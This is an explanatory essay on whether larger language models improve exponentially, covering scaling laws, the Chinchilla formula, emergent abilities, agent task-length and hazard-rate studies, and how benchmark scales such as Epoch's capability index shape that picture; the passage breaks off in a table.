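# Do larger AI models improve exponentially? Model size and ability in reasoning, prose and design

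## What does it mean to say that bigger models improve exponentially?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, a very large set of adjustable numbers. Developers have spent years building models with more parameters and training them on more text with more computing power. These models now write code, work through mathematics, draft essays and lay out web pages. Many people who build or use the largest ones believe that ability rises exponentially with size. Whether the rise is exponential depends on what one plots on each axis.

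OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, made an early version of the claim when it released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) calls GPT-4.5 the company's "largest and best model for chat yet" and says it "excels at helping with writing and design". The announcement ends with a general rule: "With every new order of magnitude of compute comes novel capabilities." An order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

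People used similar language about Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, called it the biggest step up he had felt since the previous November and said it had "judgement, taste, and dimensionality" that earlier models lacked. Ethan Mollick, who had early access, wrote in his newsletter One Useful Thing that Fable was "a very real leap" over every model he had used. He saw improvement on every task, from an interactive map of travel times to a ten-page rhyming poem about a haircut, though he added that the model still wrote in "the same weird style". Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quoted Cherny's praise but was less impressed by the benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. He judged Fable the best model in the world by a substantial amount, "but not an Earth-shattering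 amount". He noted that on Anthropic's own composite of many benchmarks, Fable's lead over the company's Opus and Sonnet models was not accelerating.

Cherny also wrote that Fable had a "big model smell" he had not felt before. The phrase, which is older than Fable, refers to an impression of depth, common sense or feel for nuance that people attribute to sheer size and cannot easily link to a test score. A commenter under *On GPT-4.5*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recalled that when OpenAI replaced the original GPT-4 with the faster GPT-4 Turbo, users complained that the models were losing the smell as they shrank. Lockwood, in *GPT-4.5*, quotes a similar remark from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team, that lower test loss (a smaller average error in predicting unseen text) brings greater intelligence in "intangible, amazing, mysterious ways". Lockwood comments that test loss is predictable but has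 no straightforward relationship with the quality people perceive.

These impressions deserve some weight because they come from people who use the models all day. But these people usually know which model they are using. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, warned in Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* (2025) that people deeply invested in AI progress are as likely to fool themselves about a new model as to notice a real gain. None of the enthusiasts above gives a rate of improvement, either. "A leap" only compares one model with the one before it, and two points are too few to show whether improvement is exponential.

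### What makes a model bigger

Training sets a model's parameters. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, the model predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text of trillions of tokens, while an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error in later predictions. The average error is called the loss. Post-training then shapes how the model answers. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which people or programs grade the model's outputs and an algorithm makes behaviour that earns high grades more likely. A reasoning model is one that learned in post-training to write out a long chain of thought before it answers.

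Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It rises with both the number of parameters and the amount of text, so a model trained with ten times the compute is not necessarily ten times as large. Lambert guessed that GPT-4.5 had about five times the parameters of GPT-4 and was trained on twice the data, which makes ten times the compute. Inference compute is the computation a model uses to answer, and it grows as the chain of thought lengthens. GPT-4.5, the "big model" of 2025, answered without a chain of thought, while Fable 5, the "big model" of 2026, always produces one, so the two differ in more than parameter count.

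A model's parameters can be counted in two ways. Total parameters are all those the model holds, while active parameters are those used to process any one token. In a dense model, every parameter is used for every token, so the two counts are the same. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes using both shared experts and routed experts, which the model selects for each token. The blogger arrowtsx, in *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), puts DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 1.6 trillion total and 49 billion active parameters, and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, at 753 billion total and roughly 40 billion active. The DeepSeek model is therefore about twice as big by total parameters, but only about a fifth bigger by active parameters. Below,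 "model size" means total parameters unless the text says otherwise.

DeepSeek and Z.ai publish these figures with their models. The makers of closed models, which customers can use only through the company's own service, seldom do, so outsiders have to guess. One method uses speed and price, because a larger model produces text more slowly and costs more to run. The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate* reports that the research group Epoch AI used this method, drawing on facts such as GPT-4o's speed of 100 to 150 tokens a second and its price of $10 per million output tokens. However, price is only a rough guide to size. GPT-4.5 launched at $150 per million output tokens and Fable 5 at $50, and nobody outside the two companies can say how much of that gap reflects size and how much reflects better hardware or a thinner profit margin.

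Another method estimates a model's size from how much it has memorised. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested 93 models of known size on 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity, fitted a line relating score to size, and used it to estimate the sizes of closed models. Li's first version gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 9.7 trillion parameters. In *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (2026), two critics writing as Benjamin and Lawrence reran the analysis and found that the code had rounded small models' negative scores up to zero and that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both faults lowered the estimate to 1.5 trillion. They took this as a sign that the method is fragile, not as the model's true size. Li's revised paper gives 4.7 trillion for GPT-5.5, with a 90% range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion, and 3.5 trillion for Fable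 5, with a range from 1.1 to 11.2 trillion.

A tenfold range is a serious handicap here. Showing that ability grows exponentially with size requires knowing the models' sizes, and nobody outside the companies knows them for the leading closed models.

### The shapes that growth can take

In everyday speech, "exponentially" often means "a great deal". In mathematics, it means that a quantity multiplies by the same factor over each equal step of the input. Linear growth adds the same amount over each equal step. Logarithmic growth adds the same amount each time the input doubles, so each further gain takes twice as much additional input as the last. A power law multiplies the output by a fixed factor each time the input doubles. S-shaped growth starts out almost exponential, is steepest around a midpoint and then flattens towards a ceiling.

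The table applies one rule of each kind to a model of size *x*. The units are invented.

| Size *x* | Linear: 10*x* | Exponential: 2^*x* | Power law: 10√*x* | Logarithmic: 10 + 10 log₂ *x* | S-shaped: 100 / (1 + 2^(8 − *x*)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 20 | 4 | 14 | 20 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 40 | 16 | 20 | 30 | 5.9 |
| 8 | 80 | 256 | 28 | 40 | 50 |
| 16 | 160 | 65,536 | 40 | 50 | 99.6 |

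A model of size 16 is five times as able as a model of size 1 under the logarithmic rule and more than thirty thousand times as able under the exponential one. The S-shaped column nearly doubles between sizes 1 and 2, much as the exponential column does, so a reader could not tell the two curves apart from those rows alone. The power law here lags behind the logarithm at first but overtakes it between sizes 32 and 64. A power law with an exponent above one would grow faster than the straight line.

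### Three readings of the claim

"Bigger models improve exponentially" can mean that ability grows exponentially with calendar time, that it grows exponentially with model size, or that the value of what models produce grows exponentially. People switch between these meanings, sometimes within a page.

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, mostly describes the exponential in terms of time. In an essay of January 2026, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes, he wrote "If the exponential continues" and added that this was not certain. The next month he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), that the technology had advanced about as he expected, from a smart school student to a smart college student to the beginnings of doctoral and professional work. These stages are in order, but the description doesn't specify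 whether the step from school to college is as large as the step from college to a doctorate, or half as large.

If "exponentially" refers to improvement over time, it is also unclear how much of that improvement comes from size, because newer models are not always bigger. In *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, Nikolić (2026) estimated lower bounds on the size of closed models from the well-known texts they can recite. Some developers' models appeared to grow a great deal from one generation to the next, while others seemed to stay under a strict size limit. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek's report on an open model, describes a base model with 8 or 16 billion active parameters that performs on a par with V4-Pro, which has 49 billion. The report attributes this partly to better selection of training data.

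The size reading is a much stronger claim, and Amodei (2026) seems to make it in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He says that scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate a model's error to its size, data and compute, "predict an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities with increasing computing power". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said nearly the reverse in *Three Observations* (2025), where his first observation is that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". He says that these resources are chiefly training compute, data and inference compute, and that the gains are continuous and predictable however much one spends.

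Measured on a single scale, ability cannot grow both exponentially and logarithmically with compute. Amodei's remarks elsewhere suggest the relationship is logarithmic. He told Patel that other companies had found results on mathematics contests to be "log-linear" in the length of reinforcement learning, and that Anthropic saw the same across a wide variety of tasks. The most charitable reading of his later sentence is that it combines two claims, that computing power grows exponentially over the years and that ability rises with computing power.

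The result of that combination depends on the second step, as the table shows. Suppose model size doubles every year, so each row is one year. Under the logarithmic rule, ability then goes 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, which is linear in time even though size grows exponentially. Under the power law, ability multiplies by about 1.4 every year, which is exponential in time even though it is not exponential in size. Under the exponential rule, ability squares every year. In general, if size grows by a factor *g* each year, a logarithmic rule adds a constant multiple of log *g* to ability each year, while a power law with exponent *a* multiplies ability by *g* to the power *a*. An exponential trend over time therefore does not show that ability is exponential in size.

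In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) give growth rates for the inputs. Each year, hardware improvements give about 1.5 times more compute per dollar, spending grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms have the same effect as 3 times more compute. The product is 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold yearly rise in "effective compute". They say ability could grow linearly, exponentially "or anything in-between" as a result. They add a case that none of the columns covers. If AI systems speed up AI research, the growth rate may itself rise with ability, which gives hyperbolic growth, though they expect friction in any finite system to eventually turn this into an S-curve.

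In Li's data, factual recall rises linearly as model size grows exponentially. Across the 93 models of known size, each tenfold increase in parameters adds about 15.9 percentage points to the share of facts a model recalls. Going from 10 billion to 100 billion parameters takes 90 billion more, and the next gain of that size takes another 900 billion. Li argues that facts are a special case because a model has to store each one, whereas better training can pack reasoning skill into fewer parameters. The same rate therefore may not hold for reasoning, let alone for prose or design.

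A logarithmic curve also explains a disagreement over GPT-4.5. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, called the model the point "at that next order of magnitude" and said that it matched the company's projections, as The Decoder's *GPT 4.5 is "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm"* (2025) reported. Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025) saw enormous costs and diminishing returns. Both can be right, because on a logarithmic curve each step is predictable but costs ten times as much as the previous one. The curve also weakens arrowtsx's case for a plateau. GLM-5.2 scored within 4 points of GPT-5.5 on a composite index, and arrowtsx took GPT-5.5 to be at most about twice as large. On a logarithmic curve, doubling a model's size produces less than a third of the gain from a tenfold increase, so the gap should be narrow whether or not progress has stalled.

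Altman's third observation concerns value. He calls the socioeconomic value of linearly increasing intelligence "super-exponential" and concludes that there is no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop soon. Suppose each tenfold increase in resources adds one unit of intelligence. If each added unit multiplies value by 20, ten times the spending returns twenty times the value, and it pays to continue. If each unit multiplies value by only 5, each round returns less per dollar than the one before. With a constant multiplier *k*, value is a power law in resources with exponent log₁₀ *k*, which exceeds one only when *k* exceeds 10. "Super-exponential" means that the multiplier keeps rising, so that it eventually passes 10. Altman's essay offers no data on whether the multiplier does rise this way.

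Revenue is the closest thing to data. Amodei distinguishes the fast exponential growth in what models can do from a second fast exponential that follows from it, in how far they spread through the economy. He told Patel that Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, from nothing to $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025, and that he expected this growth to slow. Those figures are exponential in the strict sense. But revenue also rises when more firms sign up, and spending can grow even where ability does not because, according to Altman's second observation, the price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year and lower prices lead to much more use.

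A model's value to users can also jump when its ability improves only slightly. In *Just pick the smarter model*, the software developer Sean Goedecke (2026) gives the example of a model that costs five times as much per token but solves the problem in a tenth of the tokens, halving the bill. He also argues that a small team of very good engineers finds solutions that any number of mediocre ones would miss, and concludes that "Intelligence is a difference in quality, not quantity." If he is right that some solutions require a certain level of ability, a user whose project fails with one model and succeeds with the next will report a leap, even if the underlying ability rose by the same modest amount as the year before.

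## What do scaling laws predict that a larger model will gain?

Anyone can check Amodei's statement that scaling laws predict exponential gains in ability against the published laws. The laws directly predict loss. Researchers train many small models, fit a curve to their losses, and extend it to a model that is too expensive to train more than once.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish, Amodei and colleagues found that loss falls as a power law in model size, in the amount of training text and in training compute. Some of the trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude. They advised developers to use most of any added compute to train larger models. With ten times the compute, a developer would train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers largely followed this advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and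 DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

Two years later, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) overturned that advice. The team trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate. This rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and developers lower it as a run goes on. Kaplan's team had used one schedule for every run. Partway through a long run, before the rate has come down, the loss is higher than it would be at the end of a run planned to stop there. Using one schedule therefore made training on less text look less effective than it was.

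Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusion by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used the same compute as Gopher with a quarter of the parameters, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

### The formula and a worked example

The Chinchilla law is a sum of three terms:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss at the end of pretraining. It is the average of −ln p over the text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can fully foresee what a writer will put next. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training data. A and B set how large these terms are, and α and β set how fast they shrink as N and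 D grow. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), by four researchers at Epoch AI, re-estimated the constants using 240 of the data points, recovered from the coloured dots in a published chart. The original constants fitted these points badly. One of the 2022 paper's lead authors explained that the fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding had added to the error. The table gives the size term under both sets of constants.

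| Parameters | A/N^α, 2022 constants | A/N^α, 2024 constants |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0.183 | 0.182 |
| 70 billion | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| 700 billion | 0.038 | 0.037 |
| 7 trillion | 0.017 | 0.016 |

Each tenfold increase in size multiplies the term by 10^−0.34, or 0.457, removing about 54% of what is left. Because this proportion is constant, the absolute gain shrinks each time. Going from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters lowers the loss by 0.099, the next tenfold increase lowers it by 0.045, and the one after that by 0.021. The re-fit hardly changes these gains. Its values for A (482) and α (0.348) do not differ significantly from the old ones. It mostly changes the other terms, raising E to 1.82 and B to 2,085, with β at 0.366.

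The effect on total loss is smaller still. With 1.4 trillion training tokens and the 2022 constants, increasing a model from 70 billion to 700 billion parameters lowers its predicted loss from 1.94 to 1.89. This means the typical probability it assigns to the right next token (the geometric mean) rises from 14.4% to 15.1%. A perfect predictor would reach 18.5%.

The formula also explains why Chinchilla outperformed Gopher. Gopher's extra parameters lower its predicted loss by 0.03, but its smaller amount of training text raises it by 0.09, so its predicted loss is 1.99 against Chinchilla's 1.94. Size helps only if the amount of text grows too, which makes training expensive. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a model ten times as large with ten times the text needs a hundred times the compute. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*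 (2025) shows that the best ratio of text to size stays nearly constant as long as α and β are about equal. The re-fitted constants put that ratio at around 20 tokens per parameter, which is what Chinchilla used, while the original constants implied about 70. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), 20 is the right ratio only when the goal is the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. Developers often go far beyond it, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run.

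Toby Ord of the University of Oxford said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that halving the remaining error takes a million times as much compute. That figure fits a power law with an exponent of 0.05 and no floor, which treats all of the loss as removable. In the Chinchilla formula, the part of the loss called E is irreducible, and halving the rest takes roughly 50 to 90 times as much compute, depending on the constants used. Under either formula, each further reduction of the same absolute size takes more compute than the one before.

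Two cautions apply to the lower rows of the table. The largest model in the fit had about 16 billion parameters, and Hoffmann and colleagues noticed a slight curve in a line that should have been straight on logarithmic axes. The fit also used dense models, so it is not obvious whether N should be the total or the active parameter count in a mixture-of-experts model.

For years, researchers observed the power law without agreeing on its cause. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), by Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore of MIT, proposed one. A model represents each concept as a direction in an internal space whose number of dimensions is the model's width. There are far more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. If a model stores all the concepts with slight overlaps, its loss comes from interference between them. For geometric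 reasons, this interference shrinks in inverse proportion to the width, almost regardless of the data. If the model instead stored only the most common concepts, its loss would follow a power law only if the concepts' frequencies did too.

The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably* reports that the team examined open models from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters and found the second pattern. The measured exponent for width was 0.91, and the Chinchilla data gave 0.88, while the theory predicts 1. The exponents of 0.88 for width and 0.34 for parameters are compatible if doubling the width takes about six times as many parameters, which is plausible because wider models usually also have more layers. The theory also predicts that the power law ends once the width equals the number of tokens in the vocabulary, because every token can then have its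 own direction and this source of error disappears.

### From lower loss to greater ability

Scaling laws for loss don't predict how quickly any particular ability will grow. Most of the tokens that go into the average loss have nothing to do with solving equations, for example, so a model can lower that average just by predicting forum posts and news articles better.

Chinchilla and Gopher show how loosely a model's loss can be connected to its abilities. The formula puts their losses only 3% apart, and Chinchilla's prediction error was lower on every part of the Pile, a large collection of texts, including its section of mathematics problems. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, Chinchilla averaged 67.5%, more than 7 points above Gopher. It scored 67.2% in conceptual physics, where Gopher scored 49.4%, but it did worse than Gopher in college mathematics (32.0% against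 37.0%) and econometrics (38.6% against 43.0%). Each subject has few questions, so those two lower scores may be partly noise, but the difference in ability still varied by subject.

Some abilities seem to appear all at once. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, so nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. On some arithmetic tasks, scores stayed near zero over a wide range of sizes and then climbed steeply. A user who saw only the steep part would naturally call the improvement exponential.

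Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring rule often creates the jump. For example, a sum with a ten-digit answer might be marked right only if every digit is right. If each digit has the same chance of being right, a model with 60% accuracy per digit gets the whole answer right 0.6% of the time. At 80% accuracy per digit, this rises to 11%, at 90% to 35%, and at 99% to 90%. Steady improvement per digit therefore produces a score that stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, much of the suddenness disappeared.

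In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models of different sizes at the same pretraining loss and found that they performed about equally well. On certain tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until loss fell below a threshold, even under smoother scoring rules. So some thresholds are probably real, but they occur at a level of loss that a small model can also reach with more training. Genewein and colleagues write that scaling laws have predicted improvements in ability well over a limited range, with a phase of faster-than-linear growth and then a plateau, but that simple laws sometimes fail.

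### Small gains on long tasks

The best argument that scaling brings very large gains uses the same arithmetic as the ten-digit sum. Suppose that a task has many steps, that the model gets each one right with probability *p*, and that a single mistake ruins the whole task. The chance of completing *t* steps is then *p* to the power *t*. This equals one half when *t* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time.

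| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

Raising accuracy per step from 90% to 99% adds 62 steps, and raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 624. On a test of single steps, the second improvement would be hard to notice. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that short tests understate the value of scaling. It suggests that if people pay for long pieces of work, more compute may be worth buying even when each purchase adds little accuracy per step.

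They call the resulting growth in task length exponential, but in their own derivation the length grows hyperbolically with accuracy. Near 100% accuracy, the length is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length.

The number of steps a larger model can manage depends on how fast errors per step fall as models grow. Suppose, for illustration, that they fall at the same rate as the size term in the Chinchilla formula. A model that manages 69 steps would then manage about 151 with ten times the parameters and about 330 with a hundred times. Doubling the length would take nearly eight times the parameters. Length would therefore follow a power law in size with an exponent of 0.34, which is slower than linear growth. It would grow exponentially only if errors fell by the same factor each time developers added the same number of parameters, and the scaling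 laws above describe a slower decline.

Growth over time is easier to achieve. Sinha and colleagues calculate how accurate a model must be on each step for the length of task it can complete to double every period, as it roughly has in the time horizons measured by the research organisation METR. Starting from 50%, accuracy must rise to 71%, 84%, 92% and then 96%. The error rate must fall by almost half each time, even though the shrinking gains in accuracy look like diminishing returns. Exponential growth in task length therefore requires errors to fall exponentially, even with compounding.

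### What happens when models carry out long tasks

Sinha and colleagues also ran experiments to test how well models carry out a plan, separately from how well they make one. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total, so it didn't need outside knowledge or a plan of its own.

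Sinha and colleagues tested four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, from 4 to 32 billion parameters, and three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, from 4 to 27 billion, and had them answer without a chain of thought. Every model except the two smallest was almost perfect on the first turn, but the larger models kept the total right for significantly more turns. They were more reliable at something the smaller models already knew how to do, so knowledge cannot explain the gain. Taking a majority vote among many answers from one Gemma model did not produce the same gain. Sinha and colleagues saw no sign that the benefit of size was diminishing, but they chose not to fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes in a family.

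But the horizons were short. The best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. A constant per-turn accuracy would have to be about 95.5% or less to produce that result, but the model began close to 100%, so its per-turn accuracy must have dropped along the way.

To find out why, the team replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when every earlier answer was correct, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length alone did some harm. The drop was smaller in larger models, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100. But the more errors the earlier answers contained, the worse the models did, and greater size did not help with this. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. A model trained to continue text plausibly will tend to continue a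 text full of mistakes with more mistakes.

Qwen3 models that thought before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Thinking also greatly increased the number of additions a model could do in one turn. Without a chain of thought, DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, could not do even four, while R1, its thinking version, did over 100. Among models that thought, larger ones still lasted longer when each turn contained ten additions.

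The task is artificial, and success at it does not guarantee success at real work, where actions vary in difficulty and a worker can undo some mistakes. Sinha and colleagues also read records of failed runs on three more realistic tests and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, though they acknowledge that such judgements are subjective.

### Does the error rate stay constant?

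Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the constant-error idea to METR's data. METR had given AI agents (models that act through software tools) 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering, and measured each task's length by how long people needed for it. Ord proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. Each agent would then have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes day-long tasks half the time would complete two-day tasks a quarter of the time. Under this assumption, tasks that an agent completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as those it completes half the time, and tasks that it completes 99% of the time should be about a seventieth as long.

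The first of those predictions was somewhat off. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the task length at which agents succeeded 80% of the time was four to six times shorter than the length at which they succeeded 50% of the time. The agents failed on short tasks more often than a constant failure rate implies.

In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate. Another researcher had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, in which the chance of surviving to time *t* is exp(−(*t*/*s*)^*k*). The scale *s* stretches the curve, and the shape *k* is 1 if the failure rate is constant, below 1 if it falls as the task goes on, and above 1 if it rises. A gap of four to six times between the 80% and 50% lengths corresponds to a *k* of roughly 0.8 to 0.6. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord reports that *k* was below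 1 for every agent and near 0.6 for most, compared with about 0.37 for humans. As models improved, their failure rates dropped at every point in a task, but *k* barely changed. Ord adds that the Weibull curve gives a 99% length only a twentieth of the one from METR's own curve, and that the data cannot show which curve is right.

Reading *k* this way can mislead, because a mix of easy and hard tasks can make the failure rate seem to fall with length even when it is constant within each task. Ord mentioned this problem in a footnote in 2025. Suppose that half of all one-hour tasks are easy, with an 80% success rate, and half are hard, with a 20% success rate, so the average is 50%. If the failure rate within each kind of task is constant, success on two-hour tasks will be 64% and 4%. The average will then be 34%, instead of the 25% expected if all the tasks were equally hard.

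In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that curves of this type can never rule out a failure rate that rises within each task, and proposes running each task twice to get around this. In the example, the chance that both runs of a one-hour task succeed is the average of 64% and 4%, which is again 34%. So if the failure rate is constant within each task, two successes at one length should be exactly as common as one success at double the length. Double successes should be rarer than that if the rate falls within tasks, and more common if it rises.

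In METR's data they were generally more common. For all five of the strongest models in the first data release, the evidence pointed to a rising rate, even when Zhao compared only runs launched at different times to avoid counting shared technical faults. The second release was less clear. Three of the five strong models that allowed this comparison showed a rising rate, but none of ten did when Zhao kept only tasks that people had been timed on. The method also assumes that a long task is like a short one that goes on longer, and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. If long tasks are harder per minute, the same pattern would appear even if the agent's performance didn't decline as it worked.

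Varying the length of the same task avoids much of this difficulty. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) did that across 10,664 runs. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, the success rate best fitted a geometric decline, which is what a constant error rate per step produces. The other eight had a threshold or cliff, with strong models staying almost perfect up to a critical length and then failing. A constant error rate is a reasonable first approximation for many tasks, but it can badly mispredict the length at which a strong model will fail.

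The shape of the curve also affects how much longer a task a model can complete when it makes fewer errors. In the Weibull model, halving the failure rate throughout a task multiplies the length completed by 2^(1/*k*). This factor is 2 for a constant failure rate (*k* = 1), about 3.2 for Ord's *k* of 0.6, and about 1.6 for a *k* of 1.5 (close to Zhao's median for the second release). In each case length is a power of the failure rate, so if the failure rate falls as a power law in model size, the length of task a model can complete grows as a power law in size too.

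An agent can also complete longer tasks by correcting its mistakes. If it notices and repairs nine out of ten of its errors, its effective accuracy per step rises from 99% to 99.9%. The length of task it can finish half the time then grows from 69 steps to 693, even though it makes errors just as often.

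## Does the choice of measuring scale decide whether growth looks exponential?

People often plot two measures to show how fast AI is improving. One is METR's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. On a chart with a linear scale, it climbs more steeply with each generation of models. The other is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI calculates for each model from its results on dozens of benchmarks. The leading models' ECI scores rise in roughly straight lines. Progress looks exponential on the first chart and steady on the second, even though the two cover many of the same models.

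Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that the charts are essentially the same picture with a transformed vertical axis, and that neither axis measures AI capability itself. Judging this argument requires knowing what kinds of scale exist and how Epoch and METR built theirs.

### Order, distance and ratio

An ordinal scale gives only an order, like the finishing places in a race. An interval scale also has equal units. For example, going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same amount of warming as going from 20 to 30. A ratio scale, such as length, also has a true zero. Twenty degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as ten, because zero Celsius is only the freezing point of water. The Kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, so ratios between Kelvin temperatures are meaningful.

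A strict claim of exponential growth requires a ratio scale, because it is about the ratios between scores. An interval scale is enough for the weaker claim that each gain is a fixed multiple of the previous gain. An ordinal scale supports neither claim. Suppose five successive models score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on one test and 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 on another. Both tests put the models in the same order, but progress is linear on the first and exponential on the second. If only the order can be trusted, the scores give no reason to prefer either description.

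A benchmark score is a ratio scale for the number of questions answered correctly, since 20% is twice 10%, but rarely for the skill being tested. Lewis points out that a person who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is not 50% better at maths than a person who gets 4. The designer's choice of questions also makes each point represent a larger gain in skill on some parts of the scale than on others. Vaintrob's *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems. A model whose score suddenly rose by 20 percentage points might have become much better at mathematics in general, or it might have gained one skill that let it solve 60 similar problems.

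Benchmarks also have floors and ceilings. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that OpenAI's first GPT model and its more capable successor GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, while the much later o1 and o3 would both score almost perfectly on WinoGrande, an old and easy benchmark. A series of models that improved at a constant rate would therefore trace an S-shape on any single benchmark. On its own, the steep part of that curve would look like accelerating progress, and the top would look like a halt.

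### How Epoch builds its index

The ECI gets around floors and ceilings by joining easy and hard benchmarks into one long scale. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows this formula:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. The logistic function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve. When C equals D, the model scores 50%. The slope α sets how steeply the score rises around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML with a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI with a slope of 0.21. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 more ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

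None of these values is known in advance, so Epoch estimates them together by finding the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the scores. Two models' scores on the same benchmark indicate the gap in capability between them, and one model's scores on two benchmarks indicate the gap in difficulty between the benchmarks. Chains of such overlaps can link an early model to a recent one even if they have no benchmark in common. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method, used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They gave the program no release dates or compute figures, so the method did not force capability to rise in a straight line over time.

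The scale's zero and unit size are arbitrary. Adding the same number to every C and D leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling every C and D while halving every slope. Epoch fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the zero is arbitrary, these scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the original paper, before this rescaling, GPT-5 had a capability of 2.65.

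The distances between models come from the logistic curve. The table shows how the curve converts scores on a benchmark with a slope of 1. The odds are the share of questions a model gets right divided by the share it gets wrong.

| Score | Capability minus difficulty | Odds of a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | −2 | 0.14 |
| 27% | −1 | 0.37 |
| 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 73% | 1 | 2.7 |
| 88% | 2 | 7.4 |
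| 95% | 3 | 20 |

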